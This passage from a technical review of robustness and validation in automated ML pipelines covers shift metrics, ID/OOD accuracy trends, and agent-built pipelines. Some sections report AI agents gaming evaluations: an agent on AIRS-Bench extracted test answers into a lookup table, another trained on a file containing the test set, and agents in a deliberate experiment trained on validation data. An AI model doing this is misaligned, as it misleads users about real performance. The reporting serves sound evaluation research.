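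An average over new domains can hide a failure in one of them. The worst-domain score is a classifier's lowest score in any single domain. On satellite images, one classifier in WILDS identified land use with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its worst-domain score was at most 32.8%. The worst-domain score matters to a company that sells one classifier to many clinics, because each clinic depends on the classifier's accuracy at its own site.

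The lowest accuracy across domains is a noisy statistic, however. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% at each of ten clinics, and each clinic supplies 100 test photographs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the ten will average about 74%, which would wrongly suggest that the classifier does worse at one clinic. The noise would be worse in iWildCam, whose cameras contributed between one and 8,494 images each, with a median of 194. Evaluators can require a minimum number of images per domain or report a low percentile. For product reviews by thousands of people, Koh and colleagues use the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

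### Effective robustness

Comparing shift gaps can mislead in the same way as comparing the accuracy that two networks lose to corruption, because a mediocre classifier has less to lose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* proposed a score that takes the starting point into account:

rho(f) = acc_shift(f) − beta(acc_std(f)).

Here acc_std(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test data, and acc_shift(f) is its accuracy on the shifted data. The function beta gives the shifted accuracy expected of a model with that ordinary accuracy. To find beta, the evaluator tests a range of reference models, trained without special robustness methods, on both datasets and fits a trend. If rho, the effective robustness, is positive, the model does better on the shifted data than the trend predicts.

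Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference models score 80% and 90% at the training clinics and 66.7% and 75% at a new clinic. Trends of this kind are usually straighter on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). The models' log-odds are ln 4 and ln 9 at the training clinics and half that, ln 2 and ln 3, at the new one. The trend used to compare pipelines, beta, therefore halves the log-odds from the training clinics and converts the result back into an accuracy.

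| | Training clinics | New clinic | Shift gap | Expected at new clinic | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 94.1% | 79.0% | 15.1 | 80.0% | −1.0 |
| Pipeline B | 80.0% | 72.0% | 8.0 | 66.7% | +5.3 |

The new clinic should use A's classifier, which correctly classifies seven more photographs in every hundred. B's effective robustness matters more to developers. B may have used a colour augmentation that A lacked, and adding it to A might produce a classifier better than either.

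The choice of scale matters when a model lies outside the range of the reference models. A straight line through the raw percentages would predict 78.4% for A and change its effective robustness from −1.0 to +0.6. A real fit needs many reference models, including some as accurate as the pipeline under test.

Effective robustness can rise while accuracy on the shifted data falls. On one test, which looked for mistakes among neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted data than the same models without that training. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore recommends improving both measures.

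### How well one accuracy predicts the other

Most of the large studies of this relationship date from 2020 to 2023. The paper that defined effective robustness tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among standard models, accuracy on the original test set explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00). For three other sets of new photographs or video frames, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95. The highly accurate models that beat the trend were mainly those trained on far more data, and the leading examples beat it by only one or two percentage points.

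In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended this work to more than 3,000 models and to real changes of place and time. The linear trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data held for satellite images from later years (r² = 0.98) and, more loosely, for pretrained networks on images from new wildlife cameras (r² = 0.88). Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the same line.

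This matters for automated pipelines because a classical search adjusts hyperparameters and training length. Where the trend holds, a better search should raise accuracy at both the old and new hospitals, but it shouldn't be expected to produce effective robustness.

Pretraining can change the line. Miller and colleagues found that on iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different trend from networks trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, both followed the same trend. If a pipeline uses a pretrained network, an evaluator should fit beta to pretrained reference models, or they may credit the pipeline with robustness that came from pretraining.

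In the 2022 study *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pretrained architectures, which is closer to what image pipelines do. They tested the networks on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Accuracy on the shifted data was linearly related to in-distribution accuracy for only some pairs. For others, networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy had very different accuracies on the shifted data, or none of them worked on it.

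Of the measures Wenzel and colleagues could calculate from one dataset, in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy on a new domain. Adding accuracy on artificially corrupted images improved the prediction only a little. Accuracy on another unseen domain was a better predictor than either, which is a good reason to spend a limited labelling budget on a few hundred images from a second new clinic instead of more from the first.

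For tabular data, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 two-class classification tasks. The shifts included new schools, regions and types of health insurance. Across all the tasks, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Part of that correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others both in and out of distribution, so it is weaker evidence that the best model for one school will be the best for another.

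The accuracy of a well-tuned gradient boosting model fell by 34 points when it predicted students' answers at new schools, by 11 to 23 points on three other tasks, and by 1 to 6 points on the remaining eleven. The four tasks with the largest drops also had the largest changes in the proportions of the two classes. In-distribution accuracy and the change in class proportions together explained about 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

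Gardner and colleagues also tried methods designed to withstand shifts. Some narrowed the accuracy gap between in-distribution and shifted data, but only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. None consistently beat ordinary gradient boosting, which most automated frameworks for tabular data already include.

Neither benchmark can be used to estimate how common large drops in accuracy are, because Koh and colleagues and Gardner and colleagues both selected datasets on which standard models lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues also examined several real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, and left them out.

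### When better at home means worse elsewhere

Camelyon17 is a clear exception to the trend, since accuracy at the training hospitals poorly predicts accuracy at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, equivalent to random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but didn't remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

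Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data can have lower accuracy on data from new sources. They took ten networks already trained on the Camelyon17 task from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly all ten, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

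The effect was hard to see because the in-distribution accuracies spanned a narrow range. Teney and colleagues made it clearer by training more sets of 24 last layers at once, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. Some of these layers were less accurate at the training hospitals but more accurate at the new one. Accuracy at first rose in both places, then fell at the new hospital as it continued to rise at the training hospitals.

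Wenzel and colleagues reported never seeing such a reversal. Teney and colleagues use their own data to explain why. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band. They also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

A shortcut in the training data is enough to cause a reversal. Suppose that nurses at the skin clinic usually lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them. In a test set with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, the ruler alone gives the right answer for 95% of photographs at this clinic but only 60% elsewhere. The lesion's appearance gives the right answer for 85% everywhere. A classifier that goes by the ruler for a share w of the photographs, chosen at random, and by the lesion for the rest has an accuracy of

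85 + 10w percent at the clinic, and 85 − 25w percent elsewhere.

For every point a model gains at the clinic, it loses 2.5 points elsewhere. A pipeline that ranks its candidates on the clinic's photographs will therefore put w = 1 first, although it performs worst everywhere else. Ten times as many photographs from the same clinic would contain the same rulers, which is why Teney and colleagues doubt that more data alone can prevent reversals.

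In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data together with irrelevant features can also be enough to turn the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on data from new settings from positive to negative. They also proved a lower limit on the resulting error for a linear classifier.

Teney and colleagues connect the patterns to the size of the shift.

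| Pattern across models | When to expect it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | Mild shift | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 |
| Equal at home, very different elsewhere | Several cues work at home, but only some work elsewhere | Sketches to photographs |
| No clear trend | The same, on a task where models also differ at home | One wildlife camera site to another |
| Better at home, worse elsewhere | A cue that helps at home misleads elsewhere | Camelyon17 |
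| Poor elsewhere, whatever the accuracy at home | Extreme shift | Infographics to quick drawings |

They call this ordering informal, and nobody can reliably tell in advance where a new task belongs. Finding out takes little extra training with an automated pipeline, because its search already trains dozens of candidate models. The evaluator can save them all, including versions from different stages of training, and plot each one's accuracy on the training clinics against its accuracy on an unseen clinic. The weaker models are needed too, because the best ones have nearly equal accuracy on the training clinics and would form only a vertical band, which can't show how the two accuracies are related.

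Work since 2025 supports the idea that reversals occur only on certain datasets. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, trained networks with an adjustable penalty on features that distinguish one hospital from another. On Camelyon17, strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy at the training hospitals and raised it at the new one, from 61.9% to 72.7% over ten runs. On two collections that mix photographs from different sources or photographs with drawings, accuracy on the training and new domains rose together as usual, and the penalty didn't help.

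Users could not count on the gain on Camelyon17, because Makino and colleagues chose the strongest penalty after looking at the test results. Choosing by accuracy at the training hospitals would have set the penalty to zero. The pipeline's validation procedure therefore needs a way to choose the penalty without data from the new hospital.

Training on data from more hospitals may help only up to a point. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) added training domains while keeping the training budget fixed, and accuracy on the unseen domain first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to forcing a network to represent all domains alike, which discards cues that are useful in only some of them. This concerns one family of training methods, so it doesn't justify turning down data from another clinic, but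 it is a reason to test whether the added data helped.

### A coding agent on MIDOG25

Agent-built pipelines have rarely faced tests of this kind. Moris and Orlando came closer in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (August 2026). They had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4, build classifiers and other image models for three public medical imaging challenges.

The agent first describes the dataset and converts the files to a standard format. It then reviews the published literature and drafts a plan with a network, a loss function and a list of open questions. Next, it writes the code for loading the data, training and scoring, on top of a shared framework. Finally, it sets the learning rate, searches for augmentations within clinically plausible limits, and proposes experiments that change one design decision at a time where possible. It uses a record of accepted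 and rejected changes to guide the next proposal. A researcher starts each stage, reviews the output and launches the training runs, but nobody had to edit the modelling code.

In MIDOG25, one of the challenges, the model must classify images of dividing tumour cells as normal or atypical. The images come from several species, tumour types and slide scanners. The workflow accepted 17 of 30 experiments, and the validation score rose from 0.757 to 0.855. On 1,564 held-out test images, the final model reached a macro F1 of 0.847 and an F1 of 0.746 on the atypical class.

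Moris and Orlando then broke the results down by domain. Scores ranged from 0.731 to 0.764 across species and from 0.694 to 0.807 across scanners. They do not name the metric, but it appears to be F1 on the atypical class, because the averages of 0.748 and 0.756 are close to the overall F1 of 0.746. If so, the worst scanner is about 5 points below the overall score, and comparing it with the 0.847 would overstate the drop.

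They describe this as strong domain generalization, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. They divided the images by slide, so no slide appears in both the training and test sets, but they did not hold out any scanner or species. The test images probably came from scanners and species that the model had already seen. The result is evidence that the agent's classifier works fairly evenly across a mixed collection, which is useful to a laboratory that owns those scanners. It provides little evidence of how well the classifier would work on images from a different scanner.

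Splitting by slide was still better than splitting the images at random. The other two challenges provided no patient or slide identifiers, so the workflow split their images at random. On the three tasks from those challenges, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09 between validation and the organisers' hidden test sets, compared with 0.008 on MIDOG25. The larger drops are consistent with images from the same patient ending up in both the training and validation sets, though the hidden sets may also have differed in other ways.

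The spread across scanners is also hard to interpret. Moris and Orlando left out one scanner because it had contributed a single atypical cell, and others may have contributed few. If a scanner contributed 40 atypical cells and the classifier found 75% of them, that rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Chance alone could then produce an 11-point range between scanners on which the classifier works equally well. Moris and Orlando used one random seed and report no confidence intervals. They also didn't give human developers or a classical automated system the same data and computing budget, so the study can't show whether the agent's choices made the classifier more robust than theirs would have. On the hidden test sets, the agent's models ranked 6th of 15 in both tracks of one challenge and 31st of 125 in the other challenge.

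A few changes would turn this into a test on an unseen domain. The evaluator would remove every image from one scanner before the agent first describes the data, let the agent build its classifier from the rest, and test the classifier on the removed images. Repeating this for every scanner would be slow, since the MIDOG25 project took seven days, but doing it for even two would give a real shift gap. The evaluator should also record what the agent reads. An agent that reviews challenge reports may learn how the missing scanner colours its images and choose augmentations to match. This is acceptable, and human developers do it too, but the score would then overstate how well the pipeline will do on a scanner that nobody has written about.

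## When the pipeline's own validation score can be trusted

An automated pipeline keeps the candidate with the highest validation score, so errors in the score can affect which classifier the user gets. The score can be higher than the classifier's accuracy on new photographs from the same clinics. Even when it is accurate for those clinics, it may give no information about accuracy at a clinic with a different lamp. Careful scoring greatly reduces the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

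### Why the winning score tends to be too high

The validation-test gap is the difference between a model's score on the data used to select it and its score on unseen data. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each one on its own random sample of 1,000 photographs. Each score has a standard error of 0.95 points, so the highest score, which the pipeline would report, will average about 92.4%, even though the selected model's accuracy on new photographs is still 90%.

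Scoring every candidate on the same 1,000 photographs reduces the problem, because an easy sample then raises all the scores together. If the candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score will average about 91.1%. When the candidates differ in quality, a lucky candidate can also be chosen over a better one.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues that measured this harm for agents on Kaggle contests. Choosing each final model by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can do this in practice, and the figure somewhat overstates what better validation could achieve, because a model chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

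### Taking the scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 runs up to eight language model agents in parallel, each with its own GPU, to revise and combine earlier programs. Its evaluation protocol has three parts.

Before the search begins, the system randomly splits the labelled data once and uses the same split in every run. The agents get 80% for training. Another 10% is a search set, whose labels the agents never see. When an agent submits a program, the system scores it on the search set in a separate container and returns only the score. The system uses the last 10% only after the search ends, to choose the winner.

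To test the protocol, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same system without it, so the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. They used 30 contests from MLE-bench, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model. The table gives the mean percentile rank on the contest leaderboards, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
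|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With the protocol, the agents kept improving for three days. Without it, they made no progress after the first.

The table implies a gain of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Uneven numbers of runs may explain the difference. Three runs on each of the 30 contests would make 90 runs, but the medal rates reported for the version without the protocol, such as 29.7% and 46.5%, are impossible with 90 runs and fit 101. Some contests therefore probably count more in that row, and the text may use a more even average. The discrepancy hardly matters because each mean has a standard error of about 4 points.

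Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the decline in long searches on noisy evaluation. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, meaning that agents gradually fitted their programs to the validation data, but two good arguments count against this. The winner chosen by its search-set score got better on the test set as the search continued, whereas overfitting should have made it worse. Choosing the winner on the untouched 10% instead also made little difference, although it should have given better winners if the agents had overfitted the search set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

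The experiment removed all three parts of the protocol at once, but in the second result the separate set for the final choice made little difference. Most of the gain must therefore come from the fixed split and the outside scoring, whose effects the experiment can't separate.

Outside scoring also prevents failures caused by coding errors rather than statistics. In one contest, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. It stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would have kept the program as its best candidate indefinitely.

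AIRA2 never trains on the 20% of labels that it sets aside, even for the final model. Losing those labels is tolerable with 10,000 photographs but a serious drawback with 500. Scores from a small search set are also imprecise, even when the split is fixed. A clinic copying the protocol should divide its photographs by patient instead of at random. IMPROVE's published description leaves unclear which images were used to choose between versions, so the first step for a system like it would be to document the split.

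### How much can an agent learn from its scores?

An agent that submits hundreds of models and sees every score could, in principle, learn the quirks of the validation set from the scores alone. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this happens with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, census records and text.

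In the first experiment, one agent searched for a good model using ordinary validation scores. A second agent compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens, roughly two lines of technical shorthand. A third agent then had to build a model from that note and the training data, without the validation set or the first agent's code. A 63-token note for CIFAR-10 listed the network's layers, the learning rate, the batch size and little else. A note this short can describe a good recipe but can't record the quirks of thousands of validation images.

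The third agent came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new best score. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. With an empty note, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the notes carried useful information.

In a second experiment, the searching agent saw only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as, or slightly better than, an agent that saw full scores on all eight datasets. The agents apparently made little use of small score differences, which are mostly noise.

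One-bit feedback also lets us calculate how far the validation score can be from the model's true performance. Let n be the number of validation images, T the maximum number of models the agent may submit, and j the number of times a model has set a new best score.

1. For a single classifier chosen in advance, the chance that its measured accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
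2. The agent's entire knowledge of the validation set is a list of yes and no answers. The first answer is always yes, so a list with j yeses can take at most N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1) forms, the number of ways to place the other j − 1 yeses. The agent could therefore have arrived at no more than N_j different classifiers.
3. Adding up the chance of a miss over all N_j classifiers gives at most 2N_j exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ_j and solving for ε gives

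ε_j = √[ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n)].

For CIFAR-10, Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 validation images and allowed 50 models and seven new bests. They divided a total risk of 5% equally among the seven new bests, so δ_j = 0.05/7. At the seventh, N_7 = C(49, 6), or about 14 million, and ε_7 = √(22.1/10,000), or 4.7 percentage points.

A sharper version of the formula uses the fact that measured accuracy varies less near 94% than near 50%. For the final classifier, which scored 93.94% in validation, it gives a true accuracy between 91.44% and 95.93%. The guarantee makes this interval roughly three times as wide as the usual 95% interval for a classifier chosen in advance, which would be about 0.7 points either way. Across the five classification datasets, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on separate held-out data by 0.0 to 1.9 points, much less than the bounds allow.

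The guarantee is less useful for small datasets. With the skin clinic's 1,000 validation photographs, the simple formula gives a margin of 10.5 points at the seventh new best. The calculation is also valid only if the user sets the limits on submissions and new bests before the search starts, rather than choosing them afterwards to get a narrower interval.

A similar bound exists for the 32-token notes, but it is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation images, it allows an error of almost 20 points. The evidence that the short notes work is therefore experimental.

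### Agents that can see the validation data

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents to maximize validation performance above all else and put the validation examples and labels in the agents' workspace. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

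At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues changed both the instructions and the agents' access to the validation data at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that an aggressive prompt alone causes overfitting. Every method of cheating they found depended on direct access to the validation data, and a separate scoring service would have blocked it.

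Short notes were a good way to detect this overfitting. A fresh agent working from a 128-token note failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. An evaluator can use the same check on a pipeline whose internal scoring is hard to inspect. But the overfitting here was blatant, so the check might miss milder cases.

These results and AIRA2's indicate that agents rarely overfit a validation set of several thousand examples if they see only scores and the scoring is consistent. Small validation sets are easier to overfit, as Schneider and colleagues found when they counted how often searches on small tabular datasets ended with worse settings.

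### The gap compared with the gain

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores for six agents on 18 research tasks. Each agent had 100 steps to improve a published baseline method and saw only validation scores. The benchmark then tested the version with the best validation score once on held-out data. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each ran three times per task.

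The benchmark measures improvement as a share of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 65% counts as 0.05. The gap is the absolute difference between the improvements on the validation and test sets. It averaged 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, while the test improvement averaged 0.13 to 0.19. A user could therefore expect most of the improvement seen in validation to carry over to the test set.

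That is less true on tasks where improvements are hard to find. Zou and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups of nine by how readily code changes led to gains.

| | Gap, lowest to highest agent | Test improvement, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks with frequent gains | 0.031 to 0.076 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Nine tasks with rare gains | 0.007 to 0.023 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The group with rare gains includes both of the benchmark's generalization tasks, which test classifiers on unseen domains, and one of its two robustness tasks, in which the model must recognise images unlike those it trained on. The other robustness task, defending a model against triggers that an attacker has planted in the training data, is in the group with frequent gains. Neither robustness task involves ordinary image corruption. The group averages give only a rough idea of the gap on any one task.

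Both the gaps and the gains in the second group look small. Autoresearch, an agent that keeps a change only if it raises the validation score, had an average gap of 0.023 there and an average test improvement of 0.035. An evaluator should therefore compare the gap with the improvement the pipeline reports. A two-point gap matters little after a gain of 20 points, but after a gain of three points it is unclear whether the search achieved anything.

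The measure also understates some failures because it counts any result below the baseline as zero improvement. An agent that gained 2 points in validation and lost 3 on the test set would have a gap of 2 points instead of 5.

### When the answers are already public

If the agent or its language model has already seen the data, memorized answers raise both the validation and test scores. The gap between them stays close to zero, so a small gap is not evidence of skill in this case.

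Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent can find them elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning research, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code behind these 11 results, they found problems in five of them. On a task that involved answering questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a table to look them up. It got a perfect score, against 0.78 for the best published method. On another task, the agent trained on a public file that turned out to contain the test set.

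The remaining problems were less clear-cut. In one, the agent chose a pretrained model whose training data probably included the benchmark or similar problems. IMPROVE may have unintentionally had the same advantage on TinyImageNet.

Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, looked for signs of memorization in tabular data. They tested a team of GPT-4o agents that study the columns, retrieve similar rows from the training data and then label each new row themselves, without building a classifier. On five well-known public datasets, including the Titanic passenger list, the agents often beat AutoGluon and two other automated frameworks. The researchers then used six datasets that they describe as newer than GPT-4o's training data. The table below gives the AUC, with the agents retrieving ten rows per prediction.

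| Dataset | Source | AutoGluon | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student depression | Kaggle | 0.912 | 0.842 |
| Postpartum depression | Kaggle | 0.997 | 0.809 |
| Students' use of AI tools | Kaggle | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| Employee satisfaction | Private | 0.946 | 0.912 |
| Rental properties | Private | 0.998 | 0.982 |
| Intensive care admission | Private | 0.915 | 0.731 |

The agents did worse on five of the six tables, and on the sixth both systems performed at about chance level. Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that the earlier success probably came largely from memorization.

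That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The paper cites Kaggle pages from 2023 for the two depression datasets, so GPT-4o may have seen them during training, yet the agents still lost on them. The best evidence comes from the three private tables, where the agents trailed by only 2 and 3 points on two and by 18 on the third. The old tables may also suit a language model for reasons other than memorization. For example, GPT-4o can use the historical fact that women and children on the Titanic were more likely to survive without having memorized any rows. The model dates from 2024, so the sizes of these differences are a poor guide to current systems.

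An agent that builds a pipeline is most likely to remember winning solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of AIRA2's success on Kaggle contests comes from recalling published solutions. A recalled solution is still useful to the owner of a new dataset if it works on that data. Recalled labels don't help with future patients, whose labels nobody has published. The safest test uses photographs that have never been online, which clinics usually have in abundance.

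### Equal scores, different classifiers

If a clinic's photographs are private, a separate service does the scoring, and the validation set is large, the validation score reliably estimates accuracy on future photographs from the same clinic. It may still be useless for predicting accuracy at another clinic.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the reason in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently on other data. The training data and validation score don't determine which of these classifiers the user gets, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

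More validation data from the same clinic can't solve the problem. Suppose, as an extreme example, that the skin clinic photographs every patient with a suspicious lesion in a second room, where the lamp is slightly bluer. One classifier learns to recognise irregular borders and another learns to recognise blue light. If the two cues always occur together at this clinic, the classifiers will agree on every photograph, however many are taken in those two rooms. A few dozen photographs from a clinic with only one lamp would be enough to distinguish them.

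D'Amour and colleagues showed that the effect occurs in ordinary networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They found a similar pattern in networks that grade eye disease from retinal photographs, where accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

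Underspecification differs from the reversals that Teney and colleagues found on Camelyon17, where the validation score ranked the wrong classifier higher. In an underspecified pipeline, the candidates' validation scores are tied, so the choice between them is random and can still miss a much more accurate network. Suppose a search ends with 20 networks, all tied in validation, whose accuracies at a new hospital follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the same as between random seeds on Camelyon17. A random pick would get the average accuracy, on average, while the best of the 20 would be about 12 points better.

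No selection rule will always find the best network, but an imperfect rule can still help. If some other measurement has a correlation of r with accuracy at the new hospital, choosing the network with the highest value gains r × 12 points on average. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore add 6 points without extra training. To measure how much accuracy varies between seeds, an evaluator can train the pipeline's final design from five or ten seeds and test every copy, not just the selected one, on corrupted images or on photographs from another clinic.

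### Choosing a model for places nobody has seen

If the designer can't use the ordinary validation score to choose between candidates, they need another rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues this for domain generalization, which tries to train models that work in unseen domains: a training method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. Every such method has hyperparameters that someone must set, and a researcher who sets them using accuracy in the test domain has used information that a real user wouldn't have.

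The paper introduced DomainBed, a set of datasets and programs for comparing methods under the same selection rules. It offers three.

| Rule | How it scores a candidate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source domains | Accuracy on held-out images from all the training domains together | Can reward cues that work only in those domains |
| Held-out domain | Accuracy on a training domain left out of training, averaged over each domain in turn | Needs many training runs, each with one domain fewer |
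| Target data | Accuracy on labelled images from the test domain | Needs labels that the user may not have |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the third rule as a way to learn what a method could achieve, not as a fair way to compare methods. To limit its advantage, they train every candidate for the same number of steps instead of using the target data to decide when to stop.

The choice of model selection rule can matter more than the choice of training method. In Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's datasets, models sort handwritten digits into two groups. Colour predicts the group in the training domains, but the relationship is reversed in one test domain. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed to ignore such cues, averaged about 52% across the domains when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on the source domains, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It averaged about 68%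 when they used target data for selection.

Most datasets showed smaller differences. Ordinary training averaged about 67% across all seven when the model was selected using source-domain data, and 69% when it was selected using target data. Under equal conditions, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point. Many published gains had apparently come from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one, or from unclear selection rules.

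Agents have since been tested on the same dataset, Colored MNIST, in FML-bench. They start from ordinary training, which gets 28.7% accuracy in the reversed domain. The AI Scientist v2, the best agent on this task, raised accuracy by 24.5 points on average over three runs. This is one of the larger improvements in the benchmark, but it brings accuracy only to about 53%, and a pipeline could reach 50% by guessing without using the images. Reporting the final accuracy next to the improvement would prevent readers from mistaking this for success.

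### Which rule should a pipeline use?

In DomainBed, selecting models by validation on the source domains generally did better than leaving out one domain at a time, even though leaving one out more closely imitates the real problem of an unseen domain. One likely reason is that most of the datasets have only three or four domains. Leaving out one of three training domains removes a third of the variety, and the settings that work best with two domains may not work best with three.

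In the more favorable results of Wenzel and colleagues, accuracy on held-out domains predicted accuracy in a new domain better than in-distribution accuracy did. Whether to hold out domains probably depends mainly on how many are available. A group with twelve clinics loses little by keeping two out of training, and the pipeline needs only one search. A group with three clinics may do better to train on all of them and select on held-out patients from each, although this leaves the selected model untested at a new clinic.

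Selection on a held-out clinic can also fail if the pipeline uses that clinic too often. An agent that receives hundreds of scores from the same clinic may gradually adapt its augmentation to that clinic's lamp. Separating the search from the final choice, as AIRA2 does, could help more here than it did on data from a single source. With two held-out clinics, the pipeline could use one to guide the search and the other to make the final choice. Nobody appears to have tested this with a team of agents.

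The guarantee from one-bit feedback doesn't extend to new clinics, because it assumes that the validation images are independent samples of the images the classifier will later be used on. For accuracy at future clinics, each clinic counts as one sample, as each hospital did on Camelyon17, so two held-out clinics give an n of 2. The formula then gives a margin of 119 percentage points, even at the first new best score.

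A user who knows where the classifier will be used can collect labels there. With 200 labelled photographs from the new clinic, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too coarse to rank similar candidates but good enough to reject one that fails completely. The user could instead add these photographs to the training set. On Camelyon17, adding even one slide from the new hospital helped. The user can try both approaches, as long as they keep a separate set of photographs from the new clinic for the final test and do not use it for training or selection.

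## Building robustness into the search

A pipeline that ranks candidate models by accuracy on photographs similar to its training data will return a robust classifier only if accuracy on those photographs happens to coincide with robustness. Designers can make a robust result more likely by changing how the search scores candidates, which options it covers, or how the pipeline combines the finished models. These changes require extra computing time or labelled photographs, and sometimes reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

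### A score that includes damaged images and new places

Pro² Agent keeps the program m with the highest validation score h(m), and the same rule works with any score. A designer could use

h(m) = w₁ × clean(m) + w₂ × corrupted(m) + w₃ × worst(m),

where the weights add up to 1. Here clean(m) is ordinary validation accuracy, corrupted(m) is average accuracy on damaged copies of the validation photographs, and worst(m) is the lowest accuracy at any clinic held out of training. The table uses invented percentages for three candidates.

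| | Clean | Corrupted | Worst clinic | Score with weights 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 74 | 70 | 83.5 | 76.6 |
| B | 93 | 82 | 78 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| C | 88 | 84 | 80 | 85.0 | 83.2 |

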